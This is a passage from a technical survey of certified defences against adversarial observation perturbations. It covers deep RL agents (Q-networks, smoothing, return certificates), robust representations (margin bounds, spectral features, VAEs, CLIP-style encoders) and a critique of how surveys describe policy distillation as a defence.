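Under this consistency assumption, an agent that follows $Q^*$ exactly takes the same action whatever the adversary displays, so it earns the same return as it would without an attack. No other policy can do better, because the adversary is free to leave the observations alone, and without an attack no policy beats the optimal one. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the optimal robust policy, and it can be deterministic.

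Li and colleagues argue that states violating the assumption are rare. If $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, a state can violate the assumption only if it lies within the perturbation budget of a discontinuity in $Q^*$ or of a state where two actions are equally good. They estimate the volume of such states at around $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. This volume is practically zero for an image.

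The estimate looks too optimistic, because ties and discontinuities usually cannot be isolated points. If "up" is best in one region and "down" in another, every continuous path between the regions crosses a tie or a discontinuity, so these states must form a surface that separates the two. The band around a surface has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon$, rather than the $\varepsilon^d$ for isolated points, and with many dimensions even that can be large. Suppose the best action depended on whether the average of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs exceeded one half. A change of one brightness level per pixel could flip the best action for about 98% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Game frames look nothing like random images, so this is not an estimate for Atari, but the example shows that a small budget does not by itself make violations rare.

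A better defence of the assumption is that many violations do little harm. When two actions are nearly tied, the wrong one is almost as good as the right one. If no value of $Q^*$ changes by more than $L\varepsilon$ within the budget, an otherwise optimal agent that is fooled loses at most $2L\varepsilon$ in value per step and $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The harmful violations occur near discontinuities or very steep changes in $Q^*$, such as when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

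However, an attacker may be able to use minor mistakes to lead an agent into serious ones. For example, a car may be heading straight for a tree, with equal room on either side. While the tree is far away, steering left and steering right are almost equally good, so a tiny error in the observed position can switch the agent's choice with almost no loss in value. An attacker who keeps switching it holds the car on the centre line until it is too late to turn. The violating positions form only a thin strip of the road, but the car spends the whole approach inside it. An agent that follows $Q^*$ exactly is immune until ordinary play brings it to a violating state, but in some tasks that happens constantly. An agent balancing a pole, for instance, keeps returning to states where pushing left and pushing right are almost equally good.

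The assumption is most believable in the setting Li and colleagues tested, Atari games with changes of one brightness level. It fails when neighbouring observations require different actions, as in the grid world where an attacker could misreport the agent's cell.

### Average error and worst-case error

DQNs are already trained to approximate $Q^*$, so if the optimal policy is robust, the failure of trained DQNs needs another explanation. Li and colleagues attribute it to the way training measures error. Suppose the states are the numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker can shift an observation by 0.01. A network estimates $Q^*$ perfectly except on 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide, where it ranks the wrong action highest. These intervals cover only 0.1% of the states, so the average error is small and the agent plays almost perfectly without an attack. But every state is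 within 0.01 of such an interval, so the attacker can cause a mistake at any time.

They proved that this can happen for any measure of error that averages over states, however small the error. A limit on the worst-case error rules it out. If no estimate is off by more than $\delta$, the network can rank a wrong action above the right one only where their true values differ by at most $2\delta$. In their example, this shrinks the vulnerable states to a narrow band around the true decision boundary. Since the true values $Q^*$ are unknown, training has to use the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The worst-case distance to $Q^*$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the worst-case Bellman error, a factor of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

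The same reasoning applies to distillation. A student may agree with its teacher on nearly all sampled observations and still disagree with it on some input close to each one.

The theorem shows that such fragile estimates exist, not that training produces them, so the experiments matter. Li and colleagues trained DQNs on several versions of the Bellman error and attacked them with ten-step PGD, using a budget of one brightness level:

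| Error that training reduces | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Average squared error | −21.0 | 21.7 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Approximate worst-case error | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,356.5 | 48,230 |
| Worst case near each observation, averaged over observations | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316.0 | 36,760 |

Unlike the first two methods, the one in the third row searches for the most damaging perturbation of each observation during training, which makes it a form of adversarial training. That search may at least partly explain why its result seems to confirm the theory. The method in the last row keeps the search but gives every observation in a batch the same weight, and it retains most of the robustness. In practice, training on the worst case near each observation seems to matter most. Concentrating on the worst observations overall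 adds little except in Road Runner.

### Policies with memory

The results so far concern policies that react only to the current observation, and they can change completely when the agent has memory. In the three-state example, suppose the agent also receives its true rewards. It can keep moving until it first earns 1, which means it has just left state 1 and is now in state 2, and then stay there. Its return is 100 from state 1, 98.01 from state 2 and 99 from state 3, compared with 50 for the coin-flip policy. The adversary cannot lower these returns, because the policy ignores the observations. However, many deployed agents receive no reward signal, and an agent without one would have to know its starting state and keep track of its own moves.

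Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that once an adversary's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, because each observation gives only partial information about the true state. The best policies for such problems typically depend on the history of observations and actions. In the grid world where their adversary had trapped a memoryless agent, they used a standard solver to compute a policy with memory that was robust to the same adversary. But they computed that policy against one known adversary, and a different adversary designed to exploit the policy might do more damage.

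### Certifying a single action

The simplest kind of certificate takes a particular trained network and bounds its outputs over all permitted inputs, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has a single input $x$, observed as 1, and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, 2x-1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x)$. Let the preferred action's lead in Q-value over the alternative be $3h_1 - 2h_2$, which equals 1 at $x = 1$. If the attacker can change $x$ by up to 0.1, then $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The lead is therefore at least $3 \times 0.8 - 2 \times 1.1 = 0.2$, so no permitted perturbation can change the action.

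With a budget of 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.2, so it cannot certify the action. The action is still safe, because the actual lead never falls below 0.4. The bound is too low because the calculation combined the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single input produces both. This looseness builds up over many layers. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method that tracks some of these dependencies and takes about three times as much computation as running the network normally.

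These bounds depend heavily on how the agent was trained. Li and colleagues measured the share of actions they could certify against changes of one brightness level. For agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, computed from output bounds, the share was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 99.1% in Bank Heist and 81.9% in Road Runner. When the penalty was computed with PGD instead, the Pong agent still scored a perfect 21 under both attacks tried, but Li and colleagues could not certify any of its actions. A certification rate of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent is vulnerable. In 2019, Fischer and colleagues had already trained a separate student network to give provable bounds.

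An agent can also use output bounds to choose its actions. CARRL (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) computes the lowest Q-value that each action could have within the perturbation budget and plays the action whose lowest value is highest. If one action has an estimated value of 10 that could be as low as 2, and another has an estimated value of 8 that could be no lower than 7, CARRL plays the second. Wu, Li and colleagues (*CROP*, 2021) say the method suits only low-dimensional environments. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) point out the more basic limit that the guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the return, not the return itself.

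CROP uses randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification that treats the network as a black box. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation many times and averages the resulting Q-values. These averages, $\tilde{Q}$, cannot change abruptly. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two best actions, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}(s,a_1) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde{Q}(s,a_2) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

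can change the smoothed agent's action. A classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but Q-values have no known range. Wu and colleagues estimate $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ from a large sample of states and clip the network's outputs to fit. The estimate matters. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and averages of 8 and 6, a range of 0 to 10 gives a radius of 0.029, while a range of 0 to 100 gives only 0.007.

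More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes the actions harder to distinguish. Wu and colleagues found that Freeway agents could tolerate a $\sigma$ of 1.0, while Pong agents needed a $\sigma$ of about 0.01 to 0.03. With so little noise, smoothing cannot certify Pong agents against a change of one brightness level in every pixel of one 84 by 84 frame, although output bounds can. This change has a Euclidean size of about 0.33 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. At $\sigma = 0.03$, certifying that radius would require a difference of 22 between the two $\Phi^{-1}$ terms, but even fractions of 0.999999 and 0.000001 give only 9.5.

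For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues could only bound how much the action changes. Turning that into a bound on the return requires knowing the environment's dynamics.

### From certified steps to a certified episode

If a certificate covers every action in an episode, the attacked agent acts exactly as it would have without the attack and earns the same return. This guarantee no longer holds if even one step is uncertified. If the certificate covers 99% of a 1,000-step episode, the attacker may be able to change the action at each of the ten remaining steps. With two possible actions at each of those steps, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible episodes to check, and with six there are about 60 million. At the 81.9% rate for Road Runner, 181 steps would be uncertified, and two actions at each would give about $3 \times 10^{54}$ episodes.

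Even these counts depend on the new episodes being as well certified as the original. The 99% applies to the states the agent visited without an attack. One changed action leads to different states, where fewer steps may be certified. A high certification rate is also a poor guide to the return, because it does not measure how much the uncertified steps matter.

Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their Pong tests, but this guarantees the return only for the starting conditions they tested. The game starts at random, and they could not enumerate every possible start.

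Wu and colleagues showed that checking all the episodes is sometimes feasible. For each state, they compute the radius within which the attacker can force only the best action, only the best two, and so on. A tree search then follows every action sequence that the budget allows, and the lowest return it finds is a guaranteed minimum. The search merges repeated states and skips branches that cannot change the result, but it works only in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same result. In Pong it gave non-zero guarantees only for small budgets. For some agents, the guaranteed minimum equalled the return under a PGD attack over a wide range of budgets. The worst-case return is then known exactly, because it can be no lower than the guarantee and no higher than the return under the attack.

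### Certifying the return directly

Kumar and colleagues avoid certifying individual actions. Their agent adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, and they treat the whole game as one random experiment. Suppose the unattacked agent reaches a given score with probability at least $p$. If the perturbations $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ over the episode satisfy $\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$, the attacked agent reaches that score with probability at least

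$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

An agent that wins 95% of its games without an attack will win at least 74% under attack if $B = \sigma$, and at least 36% if $B = 2\sigma$. Applying the formula to every possible score gives a lower bound on the average return. These bounds hold even if the attack changes some actions and the attacker saves the budget for the moments that matter most.

The formula is the same as for a classifier, but the classifier's proof does not carry over. An attacker who watches the agent's actions learns something about the noise in earlier observations and can adapt later perturbations to it, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting does not help the attacker in the worst case. They first show that a randomising attacker is no stronger than the best deterministic one. Then, working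 backwards from the last step, they merge each perturbation into the one before it without changing the bound, until the whole budget is on a single number in the first observation. The bound is exact for a one-step game whose outcome depends only on that number, so no better formula is possible without assumptions about the game.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 episodes, so the guarantees hold with 95% confidence. In CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return exceeded an undefended agent's return under attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allows, but they could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak.

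This approach gives weak guarantees for long games. Kumar and colleagues found that the certificates did not scale from one point of Pong to a full game. The bound has to hold even for a game decided by the first observation, so it cannot use the fact that an agent that loses one point of Pong can still win the others. The attacker's total budget also grows with the length of the game. Wu and colleagues allow a budget of $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, which gives a total of $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\sigma$ and 100 steps, the median return under attack is guaranteed to be at least the 16th percentile of the unattacked returns. With 1,000 steps, the guarantee drops below the 0.1th percentile, which is close to the agent's worst unattacked game. Wu and colleagues derive the formula for a fixed sequence of perturbations, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives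 the same formula for an attacker who adapts.

A guarantee on the average can also hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a quantity that penalises variation in the return $X$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big], \quad \beta < 0$$

For small $\beta$, this is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. With $\beta = -0.01$, an agent that always earns 50 scores 50, while one that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability scores 38. They find a lower bound by replacing the set of episode distributions an attacker could cause with a larger, easier-to-search set, then solving the resulting problem using sampled episodes.

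Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained only for average return, even when the certificate was for average return. The advantage was greatest for large attack budgets. In a machine-maintenance problem, the cautious agent ordered repairs earlier, so an error in the observed wear was less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the bound again, because the agent repaired machines that were still in good condition.

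The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, so the new guarantee does not cover attacks that continue through an episode. Kumar and colleagues proved that perturbing only the first observation is the worst case for their own bound, which suggests that the new guarantee could be extended to such attacks, at least for Euclidean budgets.

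## Proofs and certificates for representations

A certificate for an agent can be stated in terms of its return, but before an encoder has a downstream task, its trainer can only guarantee that a perturbation will not move the embedding very far. Whoever builds on the encoder then has to work out whether that movement could change a decision.

### The margin bound

For a linear classifier, this takes only a few lines. Let $z$ be the clean embedding and $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ the score of class $k$. The classifier chooses class $y$ because it leads every other class $j$ by some margin $m_j$. If a perturbation shifts the embedding by $\Delta$, the margin changes by $(w_y - w_j) \cdot \Delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift no longer than $r$ can change it by at most $r\,\|w_y - w_j\|$. The decision therefore cannot change if, for every other class $j$,

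$$m_j > r\,\|w_y - w_j\|$$

Suppose the norm on the right is 2 and $r = 0.3$. A perturbation can then reduce the margin by at most 0.6, so a margin of 0.7 is safe, but a margin of 0.5 has no guarantee. An attack may still be impossible at 0.5, because removing the full 0.6 requires moving the embedding by 0.3 in exactly the direction of $w_j - w_y$, and perhaps no permitted input does that.

The trainer can supply $r$ without labels, but $r$ means little by itself. Dividing every embedding by ten reduces $r$ to 0.03, but the user then needs weights ten times as large to get the same scores. The bound also assumes a linear classifier. For any other kind, the user needs a separate limit on how quickly score differences can change as the embedding moves.

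Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition and tested it on two published encoders. Both came from adversarial training with labels, one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet. The researchers froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers for new tasks, including Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes):

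| Encoder's training data | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, and so did many that didn't. These results are not certificates, because Nern and colleagues estimated $r$ by attacking the embedding, and a stronger attack might have moved the embedding further.

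Nern and colleagues also bounded the average rise in a classifier's loss under attack. For the usual classification loss on a fixed set of images, the rise is at most twice the largest weight norm of any class, multiplied by the largest shift in each image's representation, averaged over the images. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, this gives $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 \approx 8.6$, while the measured rise was 0.74. The bound is too loose to predict the damage, but it suggests keeping the weights small. When they penalised large weights, the largest norm fell to 2.1 and the rise in loss to 0.46.

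The size of the shift depends heavily on the images. For the ImageNet encoder, it averaged 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ImageNet photographs and small images enlarged to the same size. A trainer who measures $r$ on the training images therefore can't guarantee the same value for a user's images, but the user can remeasure it without labels.

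*Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that an encoder's adversarial loss on its unlabelled training task bounds the average adversarial risk on downstream tasks. This bound does not guarantee any individual prediction. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that certificates for a graph encoder carry over to a linear classifier trained on its embeddings.

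### The constant encoder

If an encoder gives every image the same embedding, its $r$ is zero for any budget, so no attack can change the decision of any classifier built on it. But the encoder is useless, because every such classifier assigns all images the same label.

The margin bound allows this encoder because it guarantees that a decision will stay the same, not that it is correct. Nern and colleagues checked accuracy separately, using labels. Training without labels needs another constraint to make the embedding vary with the image.

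Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, built such a requirement into the definition of a feature. They draw a graph that connects any two data points within a distance $T$ of each other, then give each point $i$ a number $v_i$ so as to minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{connected}} (v_i - v_j)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i = 0, \quad \sum_i v_i^2 = 1$$

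Nearby points get similar numbers, but the two constraints rule out giving every point the same number. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and later eigenvectors provide more features.

Suppose the data form two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, points in different clusters are at least $10\varepsilon$ apart, and $T = 6\varepsilon$. The feature is $1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout one cluster and $-1/\sqrt{n}$ throughout the other, where $n$ is the number of points. Moving every point by $\varepsilon$ changes each distance by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the graph keeps the same connections and the feature does not change.

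For other datasets, Garg and colleagues proved that if every point moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the list of feature values moves by at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+ - \lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^- - \lambda_2^-}}$$

apart from a possible reversal of all the signs. Here $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues, and the plus and minus signs refer to graphs with thresholds $T + 2\varepsilon$ and $T - 2\varepsilon$. Two lists of length 1 can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart once their signs are matched, so the bound is informative only when the fraction is below one quarter.

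The theorem assumes nothing about the downstream classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the features are useful for the task. The user still needs a linear classifier with adequate margins, or another classifier whose output changes slowly with the features, to get stable decisions from stable features.

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse: if any robust function that varies enough across the points exists for a dataset, their method finds one, though with weaker guarantees. A bad enough result for the spectral feature would therefore mean that no encoder or classifier could be robust on that data. In practice, many points in the graph must be closer together than the size of the perturbation, which could require an extremely large dataset. The researchers consider this theorem mainly of theoretical interest.

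On MNIST, a linear classifier on 20 spectral features did better than an adversarially trained network against large perturbations. The comparison favours the linear classifier, because the researchers computed the attacks on the network and then transferred them. They suggested using spectral features to distil the middle layers of a neural network, but did not try it.

### Guarantees for variational autoencoders

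A VAE's random codes make its reconstructions vary even without an attack. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore define robustness by a probability. They call a VAE robust if the reconstruction of the attacked image is more likely than not to fall within a distance $t$ of the reconstruction from the clean image's average code. Let $p$ be the probability that this happens without an attack. The VAE is then robust to perturbations of Euclidean size up to about

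$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest standard deviation among the code's dimensions, and $\|J\|_F$ measures how quickly the average code changes with the image. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.2$, $p = 0.977$ and $\|J\|_F = 0.5$, the safe size is about 0.8. Noise in the code helps because it hides small shifts, but too much noise spoils the reconstructions and lowers $p$. At $p = 0.5$ the guarantee disappears.

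This certificate is only approximate because it treats the encoder as linear near the image and assumes that the attack changes the average code but not the amount of noise. It also compares the VAE's outputs only with each other, so a VAE that returns the same grey picture for every input would pass. Only the reconstruction term in the training loss discourages this.

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, set the guarantee before training. They build the encoder and decoder from layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant, which is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose the encoder's average code has constant $b$, the decoder has constant $a$, and the code's standard deviations $\sigma$ are fixed. For every possible image, the clean and attacked reconstructions are then within $t$ of each other with probability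 at least $q$, provided the perturbation is smaller than

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-q)\left(\frac{t}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

With $t = 8$, $q = 0.5$ and $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, values close to those in their MNIST experiments, the formula gives 0.22 when both constants are 5 and 0.05 when both are 10. A change of 0.22 spread over an MNIST image is about two brightness levels per pixel, while the permitted change in the reconstruction is about 73. The successful attack by Kos and colleagues described earlier changed pixels by about 27 levels, far more than the guarantee covers.

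An encoder with a Lipschitz constant of zero would map every input to the same output, so lowering the constants increases robustness but removes useful variation. Barrett and colleagues found a workable range of about 5 to 10. Lower values damaged the reconstructions too much, and VAEs with higher values were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

Neither VAE theorem covers a downstream classifier, but the Lipschitz constraint provides the limit $r$ on how far the code can move, which the margin bound requires. With $b = 5$, a perturbation of size 0.06 moves the average code by at most $r = 0.3$. The trainer can guarantee this $r$ for all images and for any future linear classifier that uses the average code instead of a random sample.

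A newer method, CIVET, trains a VAE directly to lower a bound on its worst-case error. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) computes that bound over selected regions of the code space and reports stronger guarantees than earlier methods on images and wireless data.

### Smoothing an existing encoder

Smoothing can certify an encoder without rebuilding its layers. As with smoothed agents, it adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the outputs. A classifier's predictions can be combined by vote, but embeddings are vectors, and a few extreme ones can distort their average.

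*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead uses the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. If, for every permitted perturbation, more than half of the attacked image's noisy embeddings fall within $R$ of the clean centre, then the smallest ball for the attacked image has a radius of at most $R$. That ball contains at least half of the attacked image's noisy embeddings, and the ball of radius $R$ around the clean centre contains more than half, so the two balls overlap and their centres are at most $2R$ apart.

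Finding the exact centre takes a lot of computation, so Kumar and Goldstein instead use the sampled embedding with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the guarantee to $3R$, with 99% confidence. They compute $R$ from the clean image alone. For a perturbation as large as the noise's standard deviation, a ball of radius $R$ around the centre has to contain about 87% of the clean image's noisy embeddings. If $R$ is 0.1, the certified shift is 0.3, as in the first example.

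This guarantee also holds for a constant encoder. Kumar and Goldstein check for lost information by measuring the distance between the smoothed and original outputs, but this check helps only if the original encoder was useful. Their method also takes a lot of computation, since their usual settings require 10,000 noisy copies to smooth an input and a million to certify it.

A user who already has a task can smooth the encoder and classifier together, as *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) did for linear classifiers on MoCo encoders. This also works for nonlinear classifiers, but each new task needs its own certificates. *REaaS* (2023) considers users who can only query a provider's encoder. These users can still smooth the combined system, but they cannot compute bounds layer by layer without the encoder's weights.

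### Certified image-text encoders

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certified three large encoders trained on images and text: CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They scale every embedding to length 1, which makes averaging safe. Let $c$ be the average cosine similarity between the clean embedding and its noisy versions, and let $S = (1+c)/2$. After a perturbation of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$, the smoothed embedding's cosine similarity to the original clean embedding is at least

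$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big) - 1$$

as long as this number is positive. With $c = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the similarity is at least 0.57.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly with this much noise. Xia and colleagues therefore placed a small denoising network before each frozen encoder and a correction network after it. They trained both networks, without labels, to reproduce the encoder's embeddings of clean images from noisy versions. This is in effect a form of distillation, and the training target rules out a constant output unless the original encoder's output was constant.

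The table gives results for $\sigma = 0.5$. The radius is the largest perturbation for which the guaranteed similarity stays above 0.5, averaged over images:

| Encoder | Radius, original | Radius, with added networks | Images certified at 0.25 | Images certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

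These radii are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level produces a perturbation of Euclidean size about 1.5, three times the best average radius.

A similarity of 0.5 may also be too low to preserve a decision. Suppose a system matches an image to the caption with the most similar embedding. The best caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the image, its closest rival has 0.25, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The margin bound then requires the image's embedding to keep a similarity of about 0.997 to its clean value. On MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Xia and colleagues could certify a correct best match at radius 0.25 for at most 16.8% of images with CLIP and 29.2% with SigLIP 2.

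Their results for classification look much better. On 50 ImageNet classes, they certified correct answers with CLIP for 72.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 50.0% at radius 1. The 50.0% figure cannot follow from the embedding certificates, because the formula requires $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ to exceed 2 at radius 1, and the embedding results show that at most 9.2% of images meet this condition. The figure must depend on smoothing the output of the trained classifier, so the trainer could not have guaranteed it before knowing the task.

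### What fine-tuning removes

Each bound on embedding shifts applies to a particular encoder, and fine-tuning changes that encoder. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9% and the average shift grew from 0.98 to 8.93. Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder for the same task instead raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 38.4%. The shift measured before fine-tuning did not predict robustness afterwards.

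A weaker guarantee would still hold if the user could show that fine-tuning moves no embedding by more than $\eta$. By the triangle inequality, the new encoder's shift would then be at most $r + 2\eta$. But the bound $\eta$ has to hold for every permitted perturbation of the user's images, so comparing the two encoders on clean images is not enough.

A user can instead recompute the certificate. For smoothing, this takes only new samples, although the denoising and correction networks of Xia and colleagues may no longer suit the changed encoder. Spectral features have no weights to fine-tune, but adding the user's data changes the graph. The guarantee of Barrett and colleagues can still hold after fine-tuning, because it depends only on the Lipschitz constants and the fixed noise. The user has to keep both within their original limits during training, which restricts how far the encoder can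 adapt to the new task.

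## Distillation trials on agents

Researchers began distilling agents in the same year that Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) copied trained Atari agents into smaller networks and combined several agents into one. Surveys have since listed this work as a defence against adversarial attacks, although Rusu and colleagues did not propose it as one. Two later groups built defences around a student agent, but neither used the soft targets that defensive distillation relies on.

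### Copying a Q-network

A DQN outputs expected returns, not probabilities, so Rusu and colleagues had to decide what the student network should copy. They trained a DQN on a game and froze it as the teacher. The teacher played for 500 hours, taking 5% of its actions at random for variety, while the researchers recorded its Q-values for each observation. The student learned from these recordings and never chose an action during training.

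Let $q$ be the teacher's Q-values for an observation and $z$ the student's outputs, with one number per action in each. Rusu and colleagues compared three losses:

- Squared error, $\|q - z\|_2^2$, trains the student to reproduce the Q-values themselves.
- Negative log-likelihood, $-\log \mathrm{softmax}(z)_{a^*}$, trains it to pick the teacher's best action $a^*$ and ignores the teacher's other Q-values.
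- KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(q/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)\big)$, converts the Q-values to probabilities at temperature $\tau$ and trains the student to match them.

Squared error gives little weight to the small differences that often decide an agent's move. If the teacher's Q-values are 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98, a student that outputs 1.00, 1.01 and 0.98 has a squared error of only 0.0005 but picks the second action instead of the first. Negative log-likelihood gives these differences too much weight. It treats one action as correct even when another is almost as good, so it can amplify noise in the teacher's estimates.

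The KL students had the highest scores of the three in all four test games:

| Agent | Breakout | Freeway | Pong | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 303.9 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 4,589.8 |
| Student, squared error | 102.9 | 25.7 | 15.3 | 5,607.3 |
| Student, negative log-likelihood | 235.9 | 26.2 | 15.4 | 6,773.5 |
| Student, KL divergence | 287.8 | 26.7 | 16.3 | 7,112.8 |

These students had the same architecture as their teachers. Over ten games, students trained with the KL loss that had a quarter of the teacher's weights averaged 108% of the teacher's score, and students with 4% of the weights averaged 84%.

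### Sharp targets and large outputs

Papernot and colleagues used a high temperature in defensive distillation to soften the targets, because a trained classifier is usually almost certain of its answer. A DQN's Q-values, by contrast, are often nearly equal, because one move in a fast game seldom changes the expected return by much. At temperature 1, the Q-values 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98 become probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which give the student almost no guidance. At 0.01 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Rusu and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and settled on 0.01, which sharpens the targets.

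The two methods can still have the same side effect of enlarging the network's outputs. The low temperature applies only to the teacher's outputs, while the student's softmax stays at 1, so the student's outputs must lie 100 times as far apart as the teacher's Q-values to match the targets. A classifier distilled at $T = 100$ and deployed at 1 also ends up with logits about 100 times too large.

This can distort a comparison of the two networks under attack. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.5 and 1.0. An attacker who applies a softmax at temperature 1, as Huang and colleagues did with their DQN, gets probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 and a usable gradient from the teacher. The student's outputs are 50 apart, so its second probability is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ and the gradient is tiny. The student would look more robust even if the same perturbations changed both networks' actions. The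 effect would be strongest in the decisive frames, where Q-values differ most and an attacker has most to gain. Dividing the student's outputs by 100 before the softmax would make the comparison fair.

### Two papers that surveys count as defences

Rusu and colleagues did not test their agents against attacks. Their hardest test started games from positions human experts had reached, which measures how well an agent copes with unfamiliar situations, not with perturbed images. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless list the method as defensive distillation and as effective against "generic adversarial attacks". They argue that a smaller network has fewer parameters to attack. But an observation attack changes the input, not the parameters, and a small network can be as sensitive to its input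 as a large one. Ilahi and colleagues also cite Carlini and Wagner's refutation and warn that distillation may not work without other defences.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim, listing the work of Rusu and colleagues as effective against gradient-based attacks. It also lists *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) as effective against adversarial attacks in general, and credits it with an analysis of why defensive distillation fails against attackers who adapt. The main text of *Distilling Policy Distillation* contains neither an attack on an agent's observations nor such an analysis. Its "adversarial" teacher is an agent that always walks towards the penalty in a simple corridor.

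Czarnecki and colleagues studied how to distil efficiently. In 1,000 random grid worlds, they varied who chose the actions during distillation. When the student chose them, it reached the teacher's performance in about a third as many steps as when the teacher chose them. It also matched the teacher better in states that the agents seldom visited. This could help an agent under attack, because one forced mistake may lead to a state the teacher would never have entered, but the researchers did not test this.

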